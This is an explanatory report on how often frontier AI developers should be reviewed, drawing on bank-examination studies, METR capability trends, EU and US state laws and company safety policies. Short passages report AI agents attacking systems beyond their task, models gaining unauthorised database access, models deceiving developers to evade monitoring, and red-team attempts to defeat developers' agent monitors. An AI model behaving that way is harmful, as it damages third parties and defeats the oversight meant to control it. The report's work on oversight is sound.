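# How often to review frontier AI developers, and what should trigger a review

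## What an oversight schedule is and why AI strains it

An oversight schedule sets when an outside body reviews a company, the longest it may wait between reviews, and which events trigger an earlier review. Banks, nuclear power plants and airlines have worked under such schedules for decades. Governments and companies are now working out schedules for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

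A review describes a company on one date, but people rely on it until the next one. Regulators use it to decide whether to step in, and customers use it to decide whether to buy. The findings lose accuracy (staleness) as the company hires people, reorganises and changes its products. A year-old review may still be useful for a slow-changing firm, but for an AI developer it probably describes models that the company has since replaced.

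### Calendar, trigger and continuous presence

Oversight can follow a calendar, with reviews due at fixed intervals. The most important number is then the baseline interval, which is the longest time allowed between two full reviews when no signal triggers an earlier one. Calendar reviews happen even when nobody has noticed a problem. But the schedule doesn't change in response to events, so if a developer finishes a much stronger model the week after a review, almost the whole interval can pass before anyone examines it.

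A trigger is a defined event or measurement, such as a serious incident or a jump in a test score, that requires a review before the next scheduled date. It works only if someone sees the signal and reports it, and at an AI developer the people best placed to see it are usually the company's own staff.

Reviewers can also maintain a continuous presence, working inside the company with lasting access and watching changes as staff make them. Large US banks have long had resident examiners. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited bank supervisors as the precedent when he committed Anthropic, which he runs, to admitting embedded evaluators. In practice, most schedules mix the three approaches.

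Oversight varies in scope. A full review covers a developer's models, safeguards, internal use and management. A targeted review examines one question, such as what a new model can do or whether one safeguard holds. Off-site monitoring means watching a developer through the data it reports, without a visit.

Government offices, nonprofit evaluators and commercial auditors all review AI developers, but their powers differ greatly. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with the companies, while the European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act. In California, a 2025 law known as SB 53 lets developers design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), this arrangement also gives government bodies the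 power to check what the companies claim, but California still needs to strengthen the pool of organisations able to do the checking.

Nonprofits have done much of the detailed work, above all METR, which measures what AI models can do unaided. Its work in 2026 includes evaluations of single models before release, reviews of single sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and three-week attempts by one or two people to defeat the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents. These are all targeted reviews, narrower than a full bank examination.

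METR also depends on developers' consent. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. Commercial auditors usually check a company against a published standard, such as one for information security, and the company pays them.

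### How US bank supervision works

US law gives bank examiners access to a bank's books and staff, whether or not the bank invites them. Three federal agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, share the work with state regulators.

Their main instrument is the full-scope examination. A team reads loan files, tests controls, interviews managers and judges whether the bank could absorb losses that it has not yet recognised. The team then gives the bank a CAMELS rating, which covers capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Regulators added the last of these in 1997, so older literature uses the name CAMEL. Each component and the bank as a whole receive a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners set the overall score by weighing the components by judgement rather than averaging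 them, and they give particular attention to management. The bank's directors and managers learn the rating, but the public does not.

Between examinations, every bank files a quarterly "Call Report", which sets out its balance sheet, income and overdue loans in a common format. Analysts at the agencies compare the figures with those of similar banks and with the bank's own past figures. The weakness of this off-site monitoring is that the bank supplies the numbers, so a loan it has valued wrongly looks sound until an examiner checks the loan file.

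People in banking distinguish rules from supervision, and the distinction carries over to AI. A rule applies to every bank of a given class in terms the regulator has published in advance. One example is a minimum ratio of capital to assets, which anyone with the figures can check. Supervision is judgement about one bank. An examiner may find every ratio in order and still object that the bank is growing too fast, or that its board does not understand a new line of business, and may press for a change that no rule requires. Where a law such as SB 53 leaves developers to design their own practices, a reviewer must also use judgement to decide whether those practices are good enough, because there is no ratio to check them against.

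### How fast the models change

Bank examiners have a common unit, the dollar. The closest equivalent for AI is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times, which comes to about a thousand runs per model. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve gives the chance of success as

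p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. At t = h the chance is exactly one half.

Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

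METR's *Time horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put METR's current doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, compared with roughly an hour in March 2025.

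If a measure doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(g/d) over a gap of *g* months between reviews. With a doubling time of seven months, models' horizons would be a little over three times as long at each annual review as at the one before. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would be about ten times as long.

The 3.6 is only a rough figure because the horizon of any single model is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The estimate rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about twelve for Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true change could have been anywhere from close to nothing to more than tenfold. One reason for the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. The task set that METR adopted in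 January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and had to estimate the rest.

The growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that the analysis could not test.

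Doublings of an AI's time horizon can also represent different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks barely get harder for an AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, then get steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the recent doublings, which are well above 30 minutes, harder to dismiss.

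The more serious doubts are about the kinds of work the tasks leave out. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, which also makes such work easy to train on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that progress might not have sped up in the same way on work with less checkable answers. METR's November update includes some tasks with less checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

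In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with METR-style horizons inferred from a separate capability index. The real task lengths came from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend would predict.

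Someone setting a schedule does not have to settle this dispute. A doubling time of 3.6 months is probably too short for messy office work. But some of the abilities that worry reviewers most, such as breaking into computer systems, resemble METR's tasks because success is clear-cut and a developer can train on the result. For those abilities, it is prudent to plan with the short doubling time.

### Change between releases

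New models now arrive faster than most reviewers could test them. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported that Neon replaced an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, in Google's Gemini app. Any findings about Argon then described a model that the app's users no longer encountered.

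However, counting releases is a crude way to track capability. Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and its main advantages were price and speed. Much can also change without a release.

A developer can keep training a model after releasing it, then release the result under the same name. It can also improve the software around the model. A language model alone only produces text. To act as an agent, it needs a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. METR picks a scaffold for each model it tests and adjusts it to remove spurious failures, because a poor scaffold can hide the model's abilities. A better scaffold six months later can bring out abilities that the model already had when it was reviewed but that the review missed.

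A model's performance also depends on how much computing power it uses when it runs. Neon has four effort settings, the highest of which was new to Google's models that autumn. More effort does not always help. On one test of work with documents, Neon scored 33.4% at its second-highest setting and 28.0% at its highest, so a reviewer who tries only one setting may miss the model's best performance. The number of copies running together can also matter. Amodei describes a 2026 incident, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed this behavior.

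Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often begins before any public release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous at this stage, so testing before release is not enough. Its assessment of Anthropic strengthens that argument. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If that is right, some of the most important changes at a developer happen inside the company, and reviewers who follow only release dates will learn of them late.

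### What reviews cost

The natural response is to review more often, but this is limited mostly by the number of people available to do the work. METR needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time to measure one model's horizon. For one company's four releases in seven weeks, a single team working through them in turn would need four to eight weeks for this measurement alone. METR does not promise to measure every model, and its public list, as updated in May 2026, had no horizon for several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

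The tests also become less useful as models improve, because when a model passes nearly everything, the results give little information about its upper limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that for 50 replacement tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, human testing alone would take more than 3,200 specialist hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

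Reviews also burden the developer. Its engineers set up access, answer questions and check drafts for secrets, and they are often the same people who would fix whatever the reviewers find. Each outside team with access is another target for thieves. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the intruders reached no sensitive information.

Gaps between reviews also carry risks, because further training, a better scaffold or a new internal model may overturn a finding while everyone outside the developer still relies on it. Shorter gaps help only as far as reviewers can keep up. METR's reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, about two to three months after the report. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon of the best models grows by between a half and three-quarters over such a delay.

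## List the review dates that law and company policy already set

Three US state laws, a European code of practice and the companies' own safety policies already set dates for frontier AI developers. Nearly all of these dates are for the developer's own work, such as updating a report or disclosing an incident. Very few are for a mandatory examination of the company by an outsider.

| Instrument | What is due | How often | What brings it forward | Who receives it | Outside check |
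|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: Model Report | The developer's case that one model's risks are acceptable | At release, then every 6 months for its most capable models | A material change in the model, its use or the evidence | AI Office | Independent evaluators, or a written justification for using none |
| EU code: framework assessment | A check of the developer's own safety framework | Every 12 months | Signs that the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it | AI Office receives any updated framework | None on a fixed date |
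| California SB 53 | Framework review; summary of risks from internal use | Yearly; every 3 months or on the developer's own schedule | A new or substantially modified model requires a public report | Office of Emergency Services; the public | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | As in California; statement every 2 years | As in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; the public | None |
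| Illinois act (audits from January 2028) | As in California, plus an audit and a disclosure statement | Audit and statement yearly | As in California | State emergency management agency; attorney general; the public | Independent auditor |
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | Some changes in a single model's risks | The public, with redactions | External reviewers for some reports |

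### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale ("systemic") risks. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the detailed timing. Signing the code is voluntary. Following it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets the Act, though not conclusive proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

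The code's main document is the Model Report, in which a developer explains why it considers a model's risks acceptable. The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. The full report can come up to 15 business days late if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim version without delay.

For its most capable models, the developer must then send an updated report at least every six months. This is the closest thing in current AI rules to a baseline interval, although the developer is reporting on itself. It can skip the update in any of these cases:

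- the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report;
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under a test in the code's appendix.

A developer that releases a stronger model every few weeks could use the second exception often. This matters less because each new model needs its own report, but the older model may stay on sale with an old one.

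The code requires an update sooner after some changes, such as further training, new tools, more computing power at run time, new uses, or a serious incident or near miss involving the same model or a similar one. It can also require an update if better test methods show that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

The deadline depends on what caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before users get the new version. If it discovers that a model can do more than it thought, it only has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time".

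During development, the code requires lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points". A developer can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or who has access to the model. The code sets no values, so each developer chooses its own and justifies them in its safety framework. Two signatories could therefore test at very different intervals. The AI Office receives every framework without redactions, so it can at least question a lax choice.

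The developer must also assess the framework every 12 months, starting from a model's release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. The assessment covers whether staff have followed the framework and whether it will suit the models expected over the next 12 months. If time horizons keep doubling at the rate METR currently reports, the framework will have to suit models with time horizons about ten times as long as today's.

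Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". None of these powers requires it to examine any developer by a given date.

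Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office will also receive the serious incident reports for those systems.

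### California, New York and Illinois

*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its timing rules apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

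The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require any outside evaluation.

"Deploy" here means making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not require a transparency report. But every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. The law sets no date for the assessment itself, so the developer could delay it. The developer can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" by telling the office in writing.

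New York copied much of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, is responsible for the law. The office can make further rules, so it could presumably tighten some of the timing without a new law.

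The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also closes part of California's loophole by requiring the office to agree before a developer can use a different schedule for its internal-use summaries. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, so it is closer to a registration than a review.

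Illinois is the first state to require an outside examination every year. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties for large developers start a year later.

Under the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed, the developer hires and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish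 a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit is narrower than a full review. It mainly checks whether the company has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting, and it also covers internal controls. An auditor could find full compliance at a company whose framework is weak.

There appears to be no federal equivalent. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (July 2026) described the three state laws as essentially a national framework "even without federal action". A federal executive order had challenged state AI laws, but JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order did not itself override them. Overriding them would take further action by an agency or a court. The White House has since backed embedded evaluators in an accord on superintelligence.

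### Deadlines after an incident

Incident rules have the shortest deadlines. The main difference between them is what counts as an incident.

| Where | First report due | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer learns that its model was involved |
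| California | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |

All three states require a developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

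The EU code also requires the developer to send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The state laws allow a developer to amend its first report but do not require regular updates.

The states' definitions are narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts under the heading for unauthorised access only if it results in death or injury, and the same condition applies to a loss of control. The states also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code lists theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is hurt. A developer might therefore have to report a theft to the EU within five days without having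 to report it to California.

### Company policies and the effective-compute rule

Before these laws, developers set their own dates. Their early policies tied re-testing to "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

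Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework, from later that year, set the threshold at a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

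The appeal of such a rule is that tests come more often when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, a fourfold increase takes

12 × ln 4 / ln G months.

At ninefold growth a year, the gap is about seven and a half months. If progress doubled in speed, with two years' growth happening in one, *G* would be 81 and the gap would shrink to just under four months. The rule's time limit is a backstop for improvements that training compute does not capture, such as a better scaffold.

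In practice, the time limit caused trouble first. In its published history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that it finished one round of tests in 2024 three days after the three-month limit. It explained that the extra time allowed better elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) describes the resulting rule, which requires full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of fine-tuning.

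The reason for the change is plausible, since a hurried test can miss some of what a model can do. But Anthropic was judging its own lateness, and it responded to a three-day overrun by doubling the limit.

The compute part also depended on predicting what models would be able to do. The first policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning before a further sixfold increase in compute made a model dangerous. Anthropic found that its techniques couldn't predict abilities that far ahead, and relied on observation and rough estimates instead.

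In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Its main regular document is now the Risk Report, which covers the company's models together and explains how their abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* puts the interval between reports at three to six months. A May 2026 revision changed how Anthropic handles updates about individual models between reports.

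The reasons Anthropic gives for the rewrite mostly concern safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, argues that one company cannot keep overall risk low if its competitors do not act too. It also concedes that Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The second point matters more for timing, because a fixed re-testing date is less useful if nobody knows which result should cause alarm. Anthropic had already run into this problem two weeks before the February rewrite, when it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement had become more subjective than it liked.

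The new policy relies more on outsiders. Anthropic aims to have independent parties review its Risk Reports, and plans at least one review once its models can dramatically speed up AI research. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request a review, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

OpenAI moved closer to the legal timetable in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new framework's sections on model reports, outside reporting of incidents and assessment of the framework itself closely match the EU code's duties.

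METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of several developers. The developers commit to testing whether their models are approaching dangerous levels of ability, and to tightening security and access as they do. Companies can change these policies themselves, as Anthropic has done repeatedly, so the firmest dates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the ones in the state laws and the EU code.

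### One model's dates in 2027

Suppose a large developer trains its most capable model in January 2027, starts using it internally on 1 February, releases it on 1 April and upgrades it on 1 June. The developer has signed the EU code, sells in Europe and operates in all three states. It sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. The New York law is already in force, but the Illinois audit is still a year away.

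| Date | Event | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| January | Training | Lighter EU tests, if the developer has set a trigger point here. Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois |
| 1 February | Internal use begins | Nothing, unless the developer has set an EU trigger point here |
| 18 March | Two weeks before release | A confirmed EU safety framework, if the developer does not already have one |
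| 31 March | End of quarter | Summaries of any internal-use risk assessment, to California and New York |
| 1 April | Release | Full EU risk assessment and Model Report; public transparency report for California and New York |
| May | None | Nothing |
| 1 June | Upgrade | If the change is material, a new EU assessment and updated report before release. If it is substantial under the developer's framework, a new transparency report. Otherwise nothing |
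| 30 June | End of quarter | Internal-use summaries again |
| 1 October | Six months after the first Model Report | Updated EU report, unless an exception applies. A June update moves this to about 1 December |
| 1 April 2028 | A year after release | EU framework assessment, if nothing has required one sooner |

During February and March, the developer's staff may rely on its strongest model for research before any authority has received an assessment of it. The state summaries arrive at the end of March, two months after internal use began. If internal use had begun just after a quarterly summary, the wait would have been close to three months.

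The June upgrade has a different weakness, because what is due depends almost entirely on whether the developer considers the change material. If it does, it has to complete a full assessment before release, but if it considers the change minor, nothing is due that day, and the EU's next fixed date is in October. A developer in a hurry therefore has a reason to call the change minor. The AI Office could disagree and ask for access to the model, but it would first have to learn that the upgrade mattered.

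No law on this timetable requires an outsider to examine the company in 2027. The EU code comes closest, since the developer must either involve independent evaluators in its model tests or explain why it did not.

### Proposals for new dates

In a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's early decisions will shape how it manages AI risk for years. One of those decisions is how to triage incident reports, which in practice determines how quickly officials act on them. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under the current definition of an incident, developers might not have to report such a break-in if it did little harm.

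The report also recommends that California prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Developers would deploy such AI internally first, and the state currently learns about internal deployment through quarterly summaries. As a good first step, California could require its office's consent before a developer can submit these summaries less often, as New York already does.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and proposes federal legislation based on five principles, which are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Anthropic's earlier advocacy on risk assessment concerned commercially released models. In the example above, a duty tied to commercial release would begin in April and would not cover February and March. Embedded evaluators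 could cover those two months because they would already be inside the company when staff started using the model.

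## Set the longest gap allowed between reviews

The six-month and twelve-month dates in today's AI rules are round numbers. A better way to set the baseline interval is to estimate how quickly a review's findings lose their value and schedule the next review before most of that value is gone. There are no good measurements of this for AI developers, but two pairs of economists measured it for banks in the 1990s, using thousands of examinations. Their conclusions appear to conflict at first. One pair concluded that an examination's findings stay useful for up to three years, and the other that they become less informative than public data after about six months.

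### How long a bank examination stays useful

In the early to mid-1980s, some US agencies cut bank examinations from about once a year to once every two years so they could reduce their staffs. Bank failures then rose, and in 1991 Congress made annual examinations the general rule. Hirtle and Lopez (1999) tested whether annual examinations were frequent enough.

Lopez (1999), in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, sets out the method. The two economists collected the CAMEL ratings that federal and state examiners gave after full-scope examinations between 1989 and 1995. They matched each rating with the bank's financial reports for the quarter before, and with its previous rating. For each year they then fitted two statistical models:

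- an "off-site" model, which predicted a bank's rating from its reported figures alone;
- an "exam" model, which used the same figures plus the previous rating, and took account of how old that rating was.

They fitted both models to one year's data and used them to forecast the next year's ratings. The better model was the one that gave a higher probability to the rating the bank received. Both models had the latest reported figures, so any advantage of the exam model had to come from what examiners had learned on their last visit. The old rating's useful life ended at the age when this advantage disappeared.

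In 1990 and 1991, when the banking industry was under stress, a bank's rating stayed useful for 6 or 7 quarters, compared with 10 to 12 in the calmer years that followed. For banks previously rated 3 or worse, it stayed useful for only 3 to 6 quarters, whatever the state of the industry. Lopez concluded that annual examinations were reasonable, particularly for troubled banks and in bad years.

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, instead tested whether a rating could pick out the banks that would fail. They took the latest ratings of 9,880 banks at the end of 1987 and followed the banks from April 1988 to March 1990, during which time 244 failed. For comparison, they built a model from seven figures in the banks' public accounts, including capital, overdue loans and net income, and fitted it to earlier failures. They ranked the banks from worst to best by each method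 and counted how many of the failures were in the worst tenth.

| Date of the ratings | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Last two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| All of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

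A random tenth of the banks would have included about 10% of the failures, so even the old ratings carried a lot of information. But ratings predicted failures as well as the accounts did only when they were no more than two quarters old. Cole and Gunther found similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992. Their later journal article, *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), reports that the ratings' accuracy began to decline noticeably in the second or third quarter after the rating.

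The test was a somewhat unfair measure of the ratings. CAMEL summarises a bank's condition and was never meant to predict failure, and supervisors try to rescue the banks that score 5. CAMEL has only five grades, so Cole and Gunther had to break ties by averaging the component scores, although examiners don't intend that average as a ranking. These problems affected new ratings as well as old ones, so they don't explain why the old ones did so much worse.

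### Why the two answers differ

An old rating can be less accurate than new accounts and still add useful information to them. Cole and Gunther compared the two as alternatives. Hirtle and Lopez assumed that the supervisor already had the new accounts and tested whether the old rating added anything. The San Francisco Fed's *Using CAMELS Ratings to Monitor Bank Conditions* highlights this assumption when describing their result.

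The 6 to 12 quarters are an upper bound because a rating that old adds little or nothing. A supervisor who waits that long will have relied on almost worthless information for the last part of the interval. Lopez therefore advises examining again sooner, while the rating still has some value. The study can't show how much sooner, because it doesn't weigh the cost of an examination against the benefit.

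The estimate may also be too long because supervisors bring examinations forward when they see signs of trouble, so the banks with long gaps were probably the ones that looked most stable. But it could be too short because a rating reduces a long examination to one digit, and the examiners' full notes may have stayed useful for longer than the rating did.

The shorter estimate is harder to apply to AI developers than to banks. Public accounts predicted bank failures better than old ratings did partly because examiners had made the accounts more accurate. When examiners find an unrecognised loss, they make the bank record it, and the correction appears in its next report. AI developers file no comparable figures, and nobody could yet fit a model like Cole and Gunther's to them, because Cole and Gunther estimate that this takes 50 to 100 failures. A reviewer with stale findings about an AI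 developer therefore has much less other information to rely on than a bank supervisor does, which is a reason to review AI developers sooner.

Reviewers could eventually run Hirtle and Lopez's test on AI developers. Before each review, they could ask forecasters to predict its results twice, once from public information alone and once with the last review's findings as well. If the old findings no longer improved the forecasts, the interval would be too long. But five developers reviewed twice a year would produce only ten results annually, so a clear answer would take years. Until then, how fast models change is the best available substitute for the test.

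### How much models change between reviews

A measure that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(T/D) over a gap of *T* months. The table applies this formula to METR's current and earlier doubling times for AI time horizons.

| Gap between reviews | Growth if D = 3.6 months | Growth if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
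| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

An error in the doubling time matters more over a long gap. If the doubling time were off by 10% in either direction, slightly more than ErnestScribbler found in any variant, growth would be between 1.7 and 1.9 times over three months, but between 8 and 13 times over a year. Counting people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but an error that raises every horizon by the same proportion does not change the growth between two dates.

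The formula also works in reverse. To keep growth between reviews below a factor of *G*, the gap can be at most

T = D × log₂ G.

At the current doubling time, a twofold limit on growth allows 3.6 months between reviews, and a fourfold limit allows 7.2. A schedule that specifies the growth limit is safer than one that specifies the number of months. When the doubling time was seven months, a seven-month interval allowed twofold growth, but at the rate Kinniment and colleagues now report, it allows nearly fourfold. The rate could also rise again. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Whoever sets the schedule should therefore recalculate the interval at every review.

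A model whose horizon on the benchmark is ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous, because the danger also depends on who can use the model, which safeguards work, and whether a harmful plan needs skills that the benchmark leaves out. Judgement is one such skill. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. A harmful plan that depends on good judgement may have become only slightly easier while the horizon grew several times longer.

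Risk can also rise suddenly. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, was the first language model that could find large numbers of severe software flaws automatically. For anyone running vulnerable software, that one advance probably mattered more than months of steady growth in the horizon.

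Risk can rise even while the models stay the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in Anthropic's safeguards that lasted eleven months. A capability test would not have revealed it, because the problem was in how the company ran its models.

Anthropic's own risk ratings changed much less than the benchmark. Between February and August 2026, it raised its estimate of the chance that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low". At METR's current rate, horizons would have roughly tripled in that time. SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. These labels are too coarse to show how much the risk rose, but the example suggests that the growth table is a poor measure of danger. The table is more useful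 for estimating how soon a review's evidence will describe models much weaker than the ones in use.

### Balance the cost of reviews against the cost of waiting

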